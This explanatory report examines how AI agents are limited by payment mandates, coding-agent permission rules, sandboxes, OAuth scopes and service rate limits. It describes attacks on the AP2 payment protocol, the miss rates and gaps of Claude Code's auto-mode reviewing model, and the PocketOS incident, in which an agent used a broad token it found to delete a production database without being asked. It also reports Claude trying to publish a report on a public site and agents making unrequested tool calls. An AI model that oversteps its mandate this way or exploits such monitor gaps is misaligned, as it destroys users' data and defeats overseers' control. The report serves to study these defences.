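*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed published security analysis of version 0.2. The paper, from Ben-Gurion University of the Negev and the software company Intuit, identifies 48 threats and scores each from 0 to 10. The score is the average of a standard severity rating for software flaws and a rating for agent-specific risks, multiplied by 0.97 because the attacks were demonstrations, not incidents in real use. Eight threats scored high (7 or more) in at least one of five system configurations.

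Since there was no complete public system to test, the researchers built their own and demonstrated all eight threats in five attacks. In one, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50:

1. The shopping agent consists of several helper agents, and one of them compares draft mandates with the user's request. An update to its instructions has made it accept differences that seem justified.
2. A dishonest merchant's catalogue claims that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of authorisation. The merchant's quotation tool returns a price range of $50 to $80 and names no payee.
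3. The agent drafts an open mandate with a maximum of $80 and no restriction on payees. The helper accepts the merchant's explanation and raises no warning.
4. The trusted surface presents the higher maximum as headroom for the checkout, and the user approves it.
5. The merchant charges $80 for the camera, and the agent signs the closed mandates.

All the signatures are valid and the price is within the mandate's limit. The attack succeeds because the agent drafts its own limits. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface reject a maximum above the user's stated limit and flag a missing payee restriction. The surface therefore needs its own record of the user's request, since the agent's summary may be wrong.

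Another attack uses the risk information that accompanies a payment mandate. AP2 describes this information as signals collected by the trusted surface, but in AP2's reference code the shopping agent can fill in the field and nothing checks its source. A thief with a stolen card number can therefore run their own agent, report a low risk and claim that the cardholder has already passed an extra identity check. The credential provider then releases the payment credential without asking for that check.

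In a third demonstration, the agent accepts a web address in which the digit 1 replaces the letter l. It connects to an attacker who supports only version 0.1, so the purchase loses the protections against reusing mandates that version 0.2 added in response to earlier research. Aviv and colleagues cite a study of version 0.1 in which attackers could reuse mandates undetected, and another in which hidden instructions in product content changed an agent's rankings and leaked user data.

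None of the five attacks tests the budget rule. The closest threat on the list is mandate reuse, which includes using one open mandate for several purchases at once. It scored 6.3 for a single agent and 6.7 for a group of agents that can use the same authorisation simultaneously, both just below the high-risk threshold.

Eight outside raters each scored 15 of the threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell into the same severity band as the original scores. The severity scores therefore seem fairly reproducible, but they describe systems without the recommended defences. The researchers also wrote a scanner to find such weaknesses automatically. It caught 14 of the 18 threats it was tested on, all in their own system.

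The analysis shows that these attacks are possible, but doesn't measure how often they would succeed against real shops and users. The camera attack needs a dishonest merchant, a badly updated helper and a user who accepts an $80 maximum for a $50 purchase. The team also didn't test whether card networks or issuers would catch the resulting payments.

### Use in real payments

Aviv and colleagues reported in August 2026 that they had found no complete public deployment of AP2, even as a prototype, and that Google's public code covered only part of the protocol. Companies may have had private trials, but no product was publicly known by then to have handled real purchases with the full set of mandates.

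AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the official sample agents use simulated payment providers, so developers can try them without moving money. The FAQ predicts that AP2 will become critical in the "near future", when users start to delegate purchases to agents.

Google's own shopping features don't depend on the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). People can buy products in Google's AI Mode and Gemini through a separate standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol, and merchants can add AP2 to that standard for purchases made while the user is absent. Another Google feature, agentic checkout, buys things on a store's website at the user's direction.

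### Card networks, Stripe tokens and x402 wallets

Other payment systems for agents divide responsibilities differently. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in 2025, lets a merchant check that a request comes from an agent that Visa recognises, but this check doesn't limit how much the agent spends. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an agent a token in place of the card number. In both systems, the bank that issued the card still approves or declines each charge, and it can enforce the card's credit limit because it sees every charge to the card.

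Google and Mastercard have also developed Verifiable Intent, a companion to AP2. The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* describes it as a tamper-proof log of the actions a user has authorised. A party with the full log could add up an agent's purchases, but the log alone wouldn't prevent further purchases.

Stripe's SharedPaymentToken, also launched in 2025, is closer to a budget. It lets one seller charge the user's payment method up to a maximum amount before an expiry time. Stripe can enforce these limits because it processes the charges. The maximum applies to one token, so total possible spending grows with the number of sellers, as it does under the default limit in Stripe Projects.

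x402 is a protocol for paying by stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. A website answers an agent's request with a price, the agent's wallet signs a payment, and the website delivers the content. In the basic form of x402, each signature covers one payment of a fixed amount. The protocol keeps no running total, so any cumulative cap has to come from the wallet software.

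The wallet's balance also caps what the agent can spend. If a user puts $50 in a wallet and each request costs one cent, the agent can make 5,000 requests. As with a prepaid model account, automatic top-ups would remove this cap.

AP2's developers have published a sample that combines AP2 with x402 for a purchase made while the user is absent. In principle, a mandate could set a budget for x402 payments, but someone would still have to track the total spent. At one cent per request, spending $1,000 would require up to 100,000 budget checks.

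## Permission rules in Claude Code

Many of a coding agent's actions, such as deleting a folder, cost no money, so neither a dollar budget nor a payment mandate would prevent them. Claude Code limits such actions with permission rules, which its harness checks before a tool call runs. The permission mode setting determines what happens to calls that no rule covers.

### Allow, ask and deny rules

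A rule names a tool and can add a pattern. Bash is the tool that runs shell commands, so `Bash(npm test *)` covers `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, with any options. An allow rule lets a matching call run without a prompt, an ask rule makes Claude Code check with the user first, and a deny rule blocks the call.

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A more specific rule doesn't take priority. In an example from Anthropic, a user denies `Bash(aws *)`, which covers every command for Amazon's cloud, and allows `Bash(aws s3 ls)`, which only lists stored files. Claude Code still blocks the listing. If a command line chains several commands, one denied command blocks the whole line, and the line runs without a prompt only if every command in it is permitted.

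An instruction such as "never push code" affects what Claude tries to do, but only a permission rule changes what Claude Code allows. Advisory and enforced budgets differ in the same way. Rules can come from the user, the project or the user's organisation, and a deny rule from any of them overrides an allow rule from the others.

Rules for shell commands match the text of the command, and a different command line can often run the same program. Anthropic therefore warns that a deny rule isn't a security boundary around a program. It recommends the sandbox for restrictions that must hold.

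### What each mode lets through

The table lists the six modes in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The last column shows what happens to `rm -rf old-reports`, which permanently deletes a folder inside the project, if no rule covers the command.

| Mode | What runs without asking the user | The deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | Claude Code asks |
| `acceptEdits` | Reading, editing files and common file commands | Runs |
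| `plan` | Reading, plus commands that a second model approves | The second model decides, or Claude Code asks if auto mode isn't available |
| `auto` | Everything that passes the background checks | The second model decides |
| `dontAsk` | Reading and whatever the user has allowed in advance | Claude Code refuses |
| `bypassPermissions` | Nearly everything | Runs |

Deny rules block calls in every mode, including `bypassPermissions`. The one exception is that a mod (an extension the user installs) can approve a denied call, unless an organisation manages the computer's settings or the user is logged in through a Team or Enterprise plan. Ask rules also apply in every mode, although `dontAsk` refuses the call instead of asking. Allow rules have no effect in `bypassPermissions`, where calls run without them.

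### One deletion in Manual mode and in auto mode

Suppose a user asks Claude to tidy up a project, and Claude decides to delete `old-reports`, a folder with 300 files from last year. In Manual mode, the decision goes like this:

1. Claude writes a tool call containing the command.
2. Claude Code compares the command with the deny, ask and allow rules and finds no match.
3. It checks a built-in list of commands that only read, such as `ls` and `cat`. The deletion isn't on the list.
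4. It shows the user the command. If the user chooses "Yes", the command runs. If the user chooses "No" and adds a comment, Claude receives the comment as the reason and continues working.

In auto mode, a second model reviews the action in the user's place. Anthropic calls this model the classifier.

1. Claude Code checks the same rules, but it has set aside very broad allow rules, such as one that permits every shell command. They come back when the user leaves auto mode.
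2. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no review, apart from a few protected files. A shell command that deletes a folder does.
3. Claude Code checks whether the project contains work that the user hasn't saved in its version history, and passes the answer to the reviewing model.
4. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and Claude's earlier tool calls, but not the results of those calls. It also doesn't receive Claude's explanations, so Claude can't argue it into approving.
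5. It first gives a quick yes or no. If it flags the command, it reasons through the case before deciding.
6. By default, it blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. A request to "tidy up" doesn't name the folder, so the deletion should fail here. Claude is told which rule applied and can ask the user or try something safer.

If the user then writes "delete the old-reports folder", the reviewing model can treat that as approval. Anthropic says the approval covers only the action named, unless the user gives standing approval.

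Uploads are handled the same way. In a case at Anthropic, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. The reviewing model is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party. A user who wants to do so has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

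### When a person still has to approve

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. From version 2.1.283, it is the default on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Users and administrators can choose another mode, and administrators can remove auto mode. Scripts that run Claude Code without a person present start in Manual mode, where any call that needs approval fails unless a rule or another program approves it.

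A person still gets a prompt in auto mode for:

- any action that matches an ask rule
- tools that need an answer from the user, and connections to outside services that the organisation has set to "ask"
- the first time Claude's file tools read something outside the project
- reading files from a network address, which could reach another computer
- deletions that Claude Code recognises as aimed at a critical path, such as the home folder or the whole project folder

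Even an allow rule can't approve the deletion of a critical path. In a terminal, Claude Code prompts the user and refuses the command if they don't respond within two minutes. Since version 2.1.311, users can turn this prompt off, but only in `bypassPermissions` mode.

### How often people and the reviewing model err

Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts concern safe commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they look at plans more closely than at individual requests.

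Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's figures imply that neither the testers nor auto mode caught 110 of the commands.

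The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than developers with something to lose. The comparison also included only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The best source for the false alarm rate is an earlier test in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026.

| Test set | Error measured | Quick check alone | Both stages |
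|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms from 850 to 40 in 10,000 calls, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is about nine of 52 cases, which Anthropic took from sessions where an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic measured these rates with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewing model, and the default is now Sonnet 5, so they may be out of date.

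In a later pilot, Apollo Research, a UK AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The reviewing model missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in normal use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find failures.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs overall, and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

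### The sandbox

Claude Code applies permission rules and modes before a command starts, and the sandbox restricts the command while it runs. The operating system enforces the sandbox, so its restrictions still hold if an allowed command does more than its name suggests.

The sandbox is off by default. When a user turns it on, it covers shell commands and any programs they start, as Anthropic explains, but not Claude's own file tools. It has two parts:

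- **Files.** A command can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. It can read almost everything on the computer, including stored credentials, unless the user blocks them. What an agent could do with such a credential depends on the service that issued it.
- **Network.** The list of addresses a command can reach starts empty. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user about each new address. In auto mode, Claude names the addresses with the command, the reviewing model checks them together, and an approval lasts only for that command.

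Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both network and file limits. Without network limits, an agent under an attacker's influence could send private files out, and without file limits it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

The sandbox already restricts what commands can reach, so users can let sandboxed commands run without prompts. An ask rule covering all shell commands then no longer applies to them, but a rule for a specific command still does. If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude can request to run it outside, unless a strict setting prevents it.

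Anthropic's description of the sandbox includes no limits on amounts. A command that can write to the project folder may fill the disk, and one that can reach an address may send it any amount of data.

### Counting refusals

In auto mode, Claude Code counts the actions that the reviewing model blocks, both in a row and over the whole session. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, it goes back to asking the user for approval, and auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. Users can't change either limit.

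These tallies count how often the reviewing model blocks Claude's actions, not what the agent has used, deleted or sent. At the March false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent doing only harmless work would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 tool calls.

The tallies also don't guarantee that a person steps in before a dangerous action runs. Suppose an agent makes three dangerous attempts and the reviewing model has an independent 17% chance of missing each one. The chance that it blocks all three is 0.83³, or about 57%, so there is about a 43% chance that at least one succeeds.

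Reaching the threshold no longer affects an unattended run. In March, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code ended such a run at the threshold. By November, according to its guide, the blocked action doesn't run but Claude keeps working, unless the developer has supplied a program to answer prompts. An overnight script could therefore have a hundred actions refused without stopping.

Claude Code also counts unanswered prompts about deleting critical paths. After three in a session, it stops prompting and refuses any more such deletions until the user sends a new message.

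### One permission, a thousand uses

Suppose a project's tests start a rented server that costs 50 cents per run. The first time Claude runs `npm test` in Manual mode, the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", and Claude Code saves an allow rule that applies to every later session in that project. If Claude runs the tests 1,000 times over the next month, each run matches the rule, and the cloud provider charges $500.

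Claude Code doesn't record how often Claude has used a rule, so the thousandth check has the same result as the first. The `--max-budget-usd` flag wouldn't help, because it counts only Claude's model costs, not the server's. If the user had chosen a plain "Yes" each time, they would have had to approve each of the 1,000 runs, and only they could have kept count.

Auto mode doesn't count how many times a command runs. A rule allowing exactly `npm test` still applies, so the command skips the reviewing model. Without the rule, the reviewing model might detect the repetition in earlier tool calls, but none of Anthropic's default blocks sets a maximum number of uses.

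Standing permissions are common. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow programs such as Python that can run almost anything. It's unclear whether these two percentages are of all users or only of those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode.

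Users can build the missing counter with a hook, a program that Claude Code runs before a tool call and that can refuse the call. To enforce a budget of 100 test runs, the hook could count each run in a file and refuse any after the hundredth. Hooks run outside the sandbox, so the file can sit in a folder where sandboxed commands can't write. The user would also need a deny rule to stop Claude's file tools from editing the file.

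### The same kinds of rule in OpenAI's Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also combines rules, a sandbox and an optional reviewing model, but its local sandbox is on by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands can write only to the project folder and temporary folders and have no network access. An approval policy sets when Codex must ask to exceed these limits. Users can allow commands by their opening words, such as `cargo test`, and a deny rule for a web address always overrides an allow rule. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewing model judges only actions that would otherwise need a person's approval and, unlike Claude Code's, can read the results of tool calls. In mid-2026, Codex interrupted the agent's turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The second limit caps the rate of refusals, so an agent refused one time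 in ten, evenly spread, would never reach it. Neither guide describes a limit on how often Codex can use a command once a rule allows it.

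## Credential scopes in OAuth and the Model Context Protocol

Permission rules in Claude Code limit what an agent does from the user's computer. When the agent reads a mailbox or changes code on a hosting site, the service separately checks whether the credential sent with the request allows the action. Many services issue these credentials through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without revealing the password.

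### From consent to use

The credential is an access token, a string that software sends with each request. (It has nothing to do with the tokens of text that a model reads.) An access token has scopes, short labels for the kinds of access it gives, and usually an expiry time. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise today's unread email:

1. The agent's app opens the mail provider's login page in the user's browser. The request includes the scope the app wants, which here covers only reading mail.
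2. The user logs in. The provider shows the name of the app and the access it wants, and the user approves.
3. The provider sends the browser back to the app with a one-time code, and the app exchanges the code for an access token. The app never receives the password.
4. The agent asks for the unread messages, and the harness sends the request with the access token. The mail service checks that the access token is genuine, that it hasn't expired and that its scope covers reading. It then returns the messages.
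5. If the agent tries to send a reply, the service refuses, because the scope doesn't cover sending.

When an access token expires, the app can use a second credential, a refresh token, to get a new one without asking the user again. An agent that works for 30 days might go through 720 one-hour access tokens after a single approval. The short expiry limits what a thief can do with one stolen access token, but not how long the agent has access.

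Scopes also differ in whose data they cover. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) explains that in Microsoft 365, `User.Read` lets an app read the logged-in user's profile, while `User.Read.All` lets it read every profile in the organisation. In a company with 2,000 employees, the broader scope gives the app access to 1,999 more profiles. Microsoft also has "application permissions", which work without a logged-in user and typically need an administrator's consent.

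### How the Model Context Protocol uses OAuth

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools such as searching files or creating a calendar entry. The protocol's first version, from November 2024, didn't require authentication. The protocol added OAuth in March 2025. The rules below come from the 28 July version of the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026).

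Authorization is optional in MCP, and the OAuth rules apply only to servers that agents reach over the web. A server running on the user's own computer takes its credentials from settings already stored in its environment.

An agent's app (the client) first contacts a protected server without an access token. The server rejects the request and should name the scopes the client needs, such as `files:read`. The client then takes the user through a consent process like the one above. The client must state which server the access token is for, and servers must reject tokens issued for other servers, so a malicious server can't use a token it receives to log in to another MCP server.

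If the server doesn't name any scopes, the client asks for every scope on the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain only what basic functions need, but if it is long, the client will get a broad access token from the start.

An agent may find out halfway through a task that it needs more access. MCP calls the process for this step-up authorization. Suppose the agent has been reading files and now wants to save one:

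1. The agent calls the tool for saving a file, and the client sends the request with its current access token.
2. The server returns error 403 with the reason `insufficient_scope` and the scope it needs, `files:write`.
3. The client adds this scope to those it requested before and asks for a new access token with both, `files:read` and `files:write`.
4. The user approves the request in the browser.
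5. The client repeats the original call. If this keeps failing, it should give up after a few attempts.

The process adds scopes but has no step for giving them up. An agent that needs a different scope at each of ten stages will have all ten by the end. The Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after MCP, says the July version clarified that clients should keep earlier scopes and how they can request refresh tokens. It says this is because agents' tasks may run for a long time and need more access as they go. Dropping earlier scopes would interrupt such tasks, since the agent would have to ask again whenever it returned to an earlier kind of work.

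WorkOS, which sells login software, points out that step-up authorization doesn't check that a person is still there. In its example, a user grants an agent `admin:write` when connecting a server. Three hours later, the agent calls a tool that deletes the production database, and the call succeeds because the scope is sufficient. MCP has no standard way for the server to demand a fresh confirmation before the call runs.

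Product support has also been uneven. In February 2026, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026) that the program offered no way to approve extra scopes during a session, so the user had to log out and repeat the whole consent process. A developer who often runs into this problem has a reason to request every scope at the start.

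Many MCP servers don't use OAuth. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) found 7,973 live servers on the internet. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools without authentication, 29% relied on a fixed key and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the unauthenticated servers sampled seemed to be tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records. Each of the 119 OAuth servers tested in detail had at least one security flaw.

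*Exposed by Design* (2026) gives a higher figure, with 380 of 414 audited servers (91.8%) lacking OAuth. The samples differ, so the two figures don't show a trend. Scopes can't restrict anyone on a server without authentication, because there is no access token to attach them to.

### Broad and narrow tokens on GitHub

GitHub, the code-hosting service, lets a user create two types of personal access token, a credential the user generates on a settings page and gives to a program. The older type, called classic, grants broad access, while the newer fine-grained type grants narrower access. The table draws on GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*.

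| | Classic token | Fine-grained token |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories (code projects) | All those the user can reach, in personal and organisation accounts | Those of one owner, or only selected ones |
| Kinds of access | Broad scopes | Dozens of separate permissions, each for reading, writing or administration |
| Expiry | Optional | The user chooses a date or none, unless the organisation sets a maximum |
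| Organisation's control | Can restrict classic tokens | Can require approval for each token |
| Main gaps | A few | Can't cover several organisations at once, or GitHub's package storage |

Suppose a developer with access to 200 repositories asks an agent to fix a bug in one of them. A classic token with the `repo` scope, which GitHub (2022) describes as giving broad access to all data in private repositories, would give the agent access to all 200. A fine-grained token could grant read and write access to the code in that one repository and expire after a week. Like all fine-grained tokens, it would still let the agent read every public repository on GitHub.

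Credentials with broad access are often more convenient. *GitHub Tokens for GitHub CLI* (Suominen, 2026), a personal blog post, compares the ways to log in to GitHub's command-line program, which a coding agent with a shell can also use. Logging in through the browser gives full access with no expiry date. A classic token needs three scopes, including `repo`, for the program to work fully, and Suominen says it has "zero compatibility surprises".

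GitHub also limits each user to 50 fine-grained tokens and recommends a GitHub App, a different kind of credential, for larger numbers. A developer who created ten tokens a day, one per task, would reach the limit on the fifth day unless they deleted old ones.

### What a narrow token leaves open

The form for a fine-grained token has fields for the owner, the repositories, the permissions and the expiry date. It has no field for the number of requests or the amount of data, so the token's scope, like any permission scope, doesn't cap total use. If a service allows 5,000 requests an hour, an agent with a one-week token could make 840,000 requests without leaving its scope.

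The scope also does not limit how much data the agent can read. In the email example, the agent might need 12 unread messages from a mailbox of 40,000, but its scope covers all 40,000, so copying the whole mailbox would pass the same check as reading the 12.

Agents sometimes do more than users ask. *OverAct* (2026) collected 340 tool calls from 100 test episodes that went beyond the user's request and had people judge them. The judges considered 71.2% unwanted, 17.0% neutral and 11.8% wanted. In the paper's baseline runs, half of the excess calls were exploratory, mostly fetching more information related to the request. A scope that allows reading wouldn't stop these calls. The percentages apply only to calls already flagged as excessive, so they don't show what share of all calls is unwanted.

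Scopes also don't control what happens to data after a service returns it. Suppose an agent has one access token for reading a private repository and another for posting on a public forum. Both are narrow, but together they allow the agent to publish the private code, and each service receives only a request that its token permits. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) notes that MCP has no field stating how sensitive the data sent to a server may be. It proposes a check in the agent-side software that would compare the data's sensitivity with the level each server is cleared for.

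An agent with a browser may not need a scoped access token. A website that a user has logged in to normally lets the browser do whatever the user can do there, so the limits on an OAuth access token don't apply. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. It found that ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, opened Gmail without asking permission, although the same action required permission when done locally. The paper treats this as the exception among the five.

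### Putting amounts into an access token

A scope is a fixed label. It works for "read this profile" but not for "transfer €45 to Merchant A", since no provider could publish a label for every amount and payee. The internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, RFC 9396) adds a field called `authorization_details` for details such as the amount and payee.

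In one OAuth example, an app wants to transfer €123.50 to a merchant. Its request states the type of action (starting a payment), the amount, the currency, and the merchant's name and account number. The authorization server (the system that issues access tokens) uses these details to ask the user for consent, then issues an access token tied to them. The authorization server and the payment service enforce the limits together.

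The amount describes a single transfer. RFC 9396 doesn't define a running total, so whether the agent could use the same access token to send another €123.50 depends on the payment service. Each service defines its own fields, so a mail provider could accept a field such as "at most 200 messages". It would have to keep the count itself, like the credential provider that tracks a budget under a payment mandate.

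Putting several kinds of access in one entry can grant more than the user intends, because an entry allows every listed action on every listed type of data. In an example from the standard, listing "read" and "write" with "contacts" and "photos" grants four rights, including writing to contacts. An app that only needs to read contacts and write photos has to send two entries, one for each right.

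MCP doesn't list RFC 9396 among the standards it builds on, and its step-up errors include only missing scopes. An agent that connects through MCP therefore can't count on using RFC 9396 to request authorization for a specific amount or payee, although a particular client and server could agree to support it.

One obstacle is that the standard gives an app no way to discover which details a service accepts, so the two sides have to agree on them beforehand. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft from Raiffeisen Bank International, proposes a way to publish these details and an error that identifies any that are missing. This would suit MCP, where an agent may connect to a server that the agent's developers have never heard of.

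### How broad the permissions are in practice

The usual advice is to give an agent the narrowest access that lets it finish its task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) checks how often a single narrowest choice exists, using Google's and Microsoft's tables of what each permission allows. The tables cover 517 Google APIs and 919 permissions for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data.

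One permission is at least as narrow as another if the second allows every operation the first does. Two permissions can both be enough for a task without either being narrower, because each allows something the other doesn't. Gmail, for example, has 14 scopes, and Xu found a set of seven in which none contains another.

Xu generated tasks from the tables, for example by grouping the operations on one type of resource. There was no single narrowest choice for 29.8–33.3% of the Microsoft tasks, depending on the type of access, and for 3.2% of Google's resource tasks. In one Microsoft task, an app has to list and create permission grants, and either of two permissions is enough. One reaches 355 operations and the other 11, but the larger set doesn't contain the smaller one, so both count as minimal. Microsoft's own four-level scale puts both at level 4.

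Xu then had six leading models choose from lists that mixed minimal and larger sets of permissions. They picked a minimal set in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures: the number of operations, the number that write data, the services reached and the administrative powers. Xu suggests showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access. The tasks come from the tables, not from records of agents at work, so the percentages don't show how often deployed agents face such a choice.

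*SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load for a particular kind of work. It flagged 8,328 that might take actions beyond what their tasks needed and confirmed this for 6,590, or 9.6% of all the skills examined.

*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) scanned the code of 2,562 MCP applications and found network calls in 1,438 of them (56%), system calls such as starting other programs in 1,237 (48%) and file access in 613 (24%). An application that makes these calls doesn't necessarily have more access than it needs, since a web-search tool has to use the network. The risk comes from the lack of isolation, because MCP servers often run directly on the user's computer, where a tool for searching documents could also read stored keys.

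*How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracked downloads of 177,000 MCP tools and found that the share of use going to tools that change something rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Write permissions therefore matter more than they did when agents mainly looked things up.

Administrators may not be able to check how broad an app's permissions are before they approve it. Longo and colleagues crawled more than 8,000 third-party apps for Microsoft 365 and found both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069. Some of these requested permission to read and change directories, calendars, chats or files across a whole organisation without an obvious reason. The study covers apps in general, but an agent that connects to Microsoft 365 gets its access through the same system.

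### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. According to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry, dated 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database while working in the staging environment, a separate copy for testing. Railway, a cloud provider, hosted the database.

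The founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the next day. He says that a single API call deleted the database and its backups, and he blames Railway as well as the agent. The Daily WTF's *empty pockets* quotes him explaining that PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove custom web domains. He says that Railway's token page did not warn him that the token could also delete storage volumes, and that he would never have stored it if he had known.

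Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, although nobody had told it to delete a database. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway also offered tokens for one workspace or one project, and a project token could be limited to a single environment. But Abdelwahab concedes that the token page didn't make the differences obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

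Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the backups. Crane wrote that they were gone because Railway kept them in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab says that the deletion made them look unavailable, that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the customer got all its data back. They may disagree largely because Crane wrote in the first day or so, before Railway had recovered the database.

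A token limited to the staging environment would have prevented this, but a cap on requests or spending wouldn't have, because the deletion took one request. But the narrower levels Abdelwahab describes limit which projects a token can access, and he mentions choosing individual permissions only for OAuth. If PocketOS needed the token to manage domains in production, a project token might still have been able to delete the production volume.

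Railway has since changed the API so that deletions take effect after 48 hours and customers can undo them until then. Its dashboard already had this delay. The change doesn't narrow the permissions of any token.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues for working out an agent's permissions from the text of each task and issuing only the credentials that task needs. Even a highly capable agent can't misuse a credential that doesn't exist. At PocketOS, however, the agent used a credential it found in a file. Issuing narrow credentials helps only if the agent can't reach old, broad ones, for instance because a sandbox blocks the files containing them.

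### Giving agents their own identity

Railway's API treated the agent's request like one from an ordinary script, because the token identified an account and not the program using it. Shared credentials also make it hard to revoke one agent's access without affecting others. Suominen notes that when a user revokes the browser login for GitHub's command-line program, every computer where they ever logged in that way loses access.

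As a remedy, Tobin South and colleagues proposed in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) to extend OAuth and the related login standard OpenID Connect with three linked credentials. One identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and the third records that the user has authorised the agent and within what limits. A service could then check whom an agent acts for, and the user could withdraw one agent's authority without affecting the others.

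Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, announced in May 2025, gives agents their own entries in the directory where companies manage staff and app accounts, so an administrator can restrict an agent separately from the person it works for. The US standards agency NIST took a first step in February 2026, publishing a non-binding concept paper to get comments on how to apply existing identity standards, including OAuth, to agents.

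Giving each agent its own identity would let a service count each agent's use separately, which isn't possible when an agent and its user share one access token. It doesn't limit how much an agent reads or how many requests it makes.

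## Messages to people and use of other people's systems

A credential's scope doesn't limit how many emails or comments an agent sends, but the service that receives them often does. Google, Amazon and GitHub set such limits, mainly to stop abuse and keep their systems running. These limits predate current agents, but they come closer than any dollar or token budget to recording an agent's influence on people, one of the nine categories in the checklist of resources.

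| Service | What the provider counts | Limit | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail in Google Workspace | Messages | 2,000 a day per user | Keeping systems healthy and accounts safe |
| | Recipients, counted again for each message | 10,000 a day, at most 3,000 of them outside the organisation | |
| | Unique recipients | 3,000 a day, at most 2,000 of them outside | |
| Personal Gmail | Messages | 500 a day | Preventing spam and keeping accounts safe |
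| Amazon's email service, new accounts | Recipients | 200 in 24 hours | Preventing fraud and abuse, protecting the sender's reputation |
| GitHub | New content, such as comments and issues | 80 a minute and 500 an hour | Preventing abuse and keeping the site available |

### Counting messages and recipients in Gmail

Google Workspace is the paid version of Gmail and Google's office programs. Google counts each user's email in several ways at once. If an agent sends five messages, each to the same ten addresses, Google counts five messages, 50 total recipients and ten unique recipients.

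Each count measures different behaviour. An agent that sends one person 2,000 messages in a day reaches the message limit with a single unique recipient. An agent that sends four announcements, each to a different group of 500 outsiders, reaches the limit on unique outside recipients after only four messages. Unique recipients is the count in the table closest to the number of people an agent has contacted, but it is a count of addresses, so a message to a mailing list presumably counts once, however many people subscribe.

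A user who exceeds a limit gets an error and can't send new messages for up to 24 hours, but can still receive mail. Google applies the limits over a rolling 24-hour period, so they don't cap the total number of messages an agent sends over time.

The limits apply to the account. Google counts messages that a delegate sends on the user's behalf, so an agent working from an employee's mailbox draws on the employee's allowance. A runaway agent could leave the employee unable to send email until the next day.

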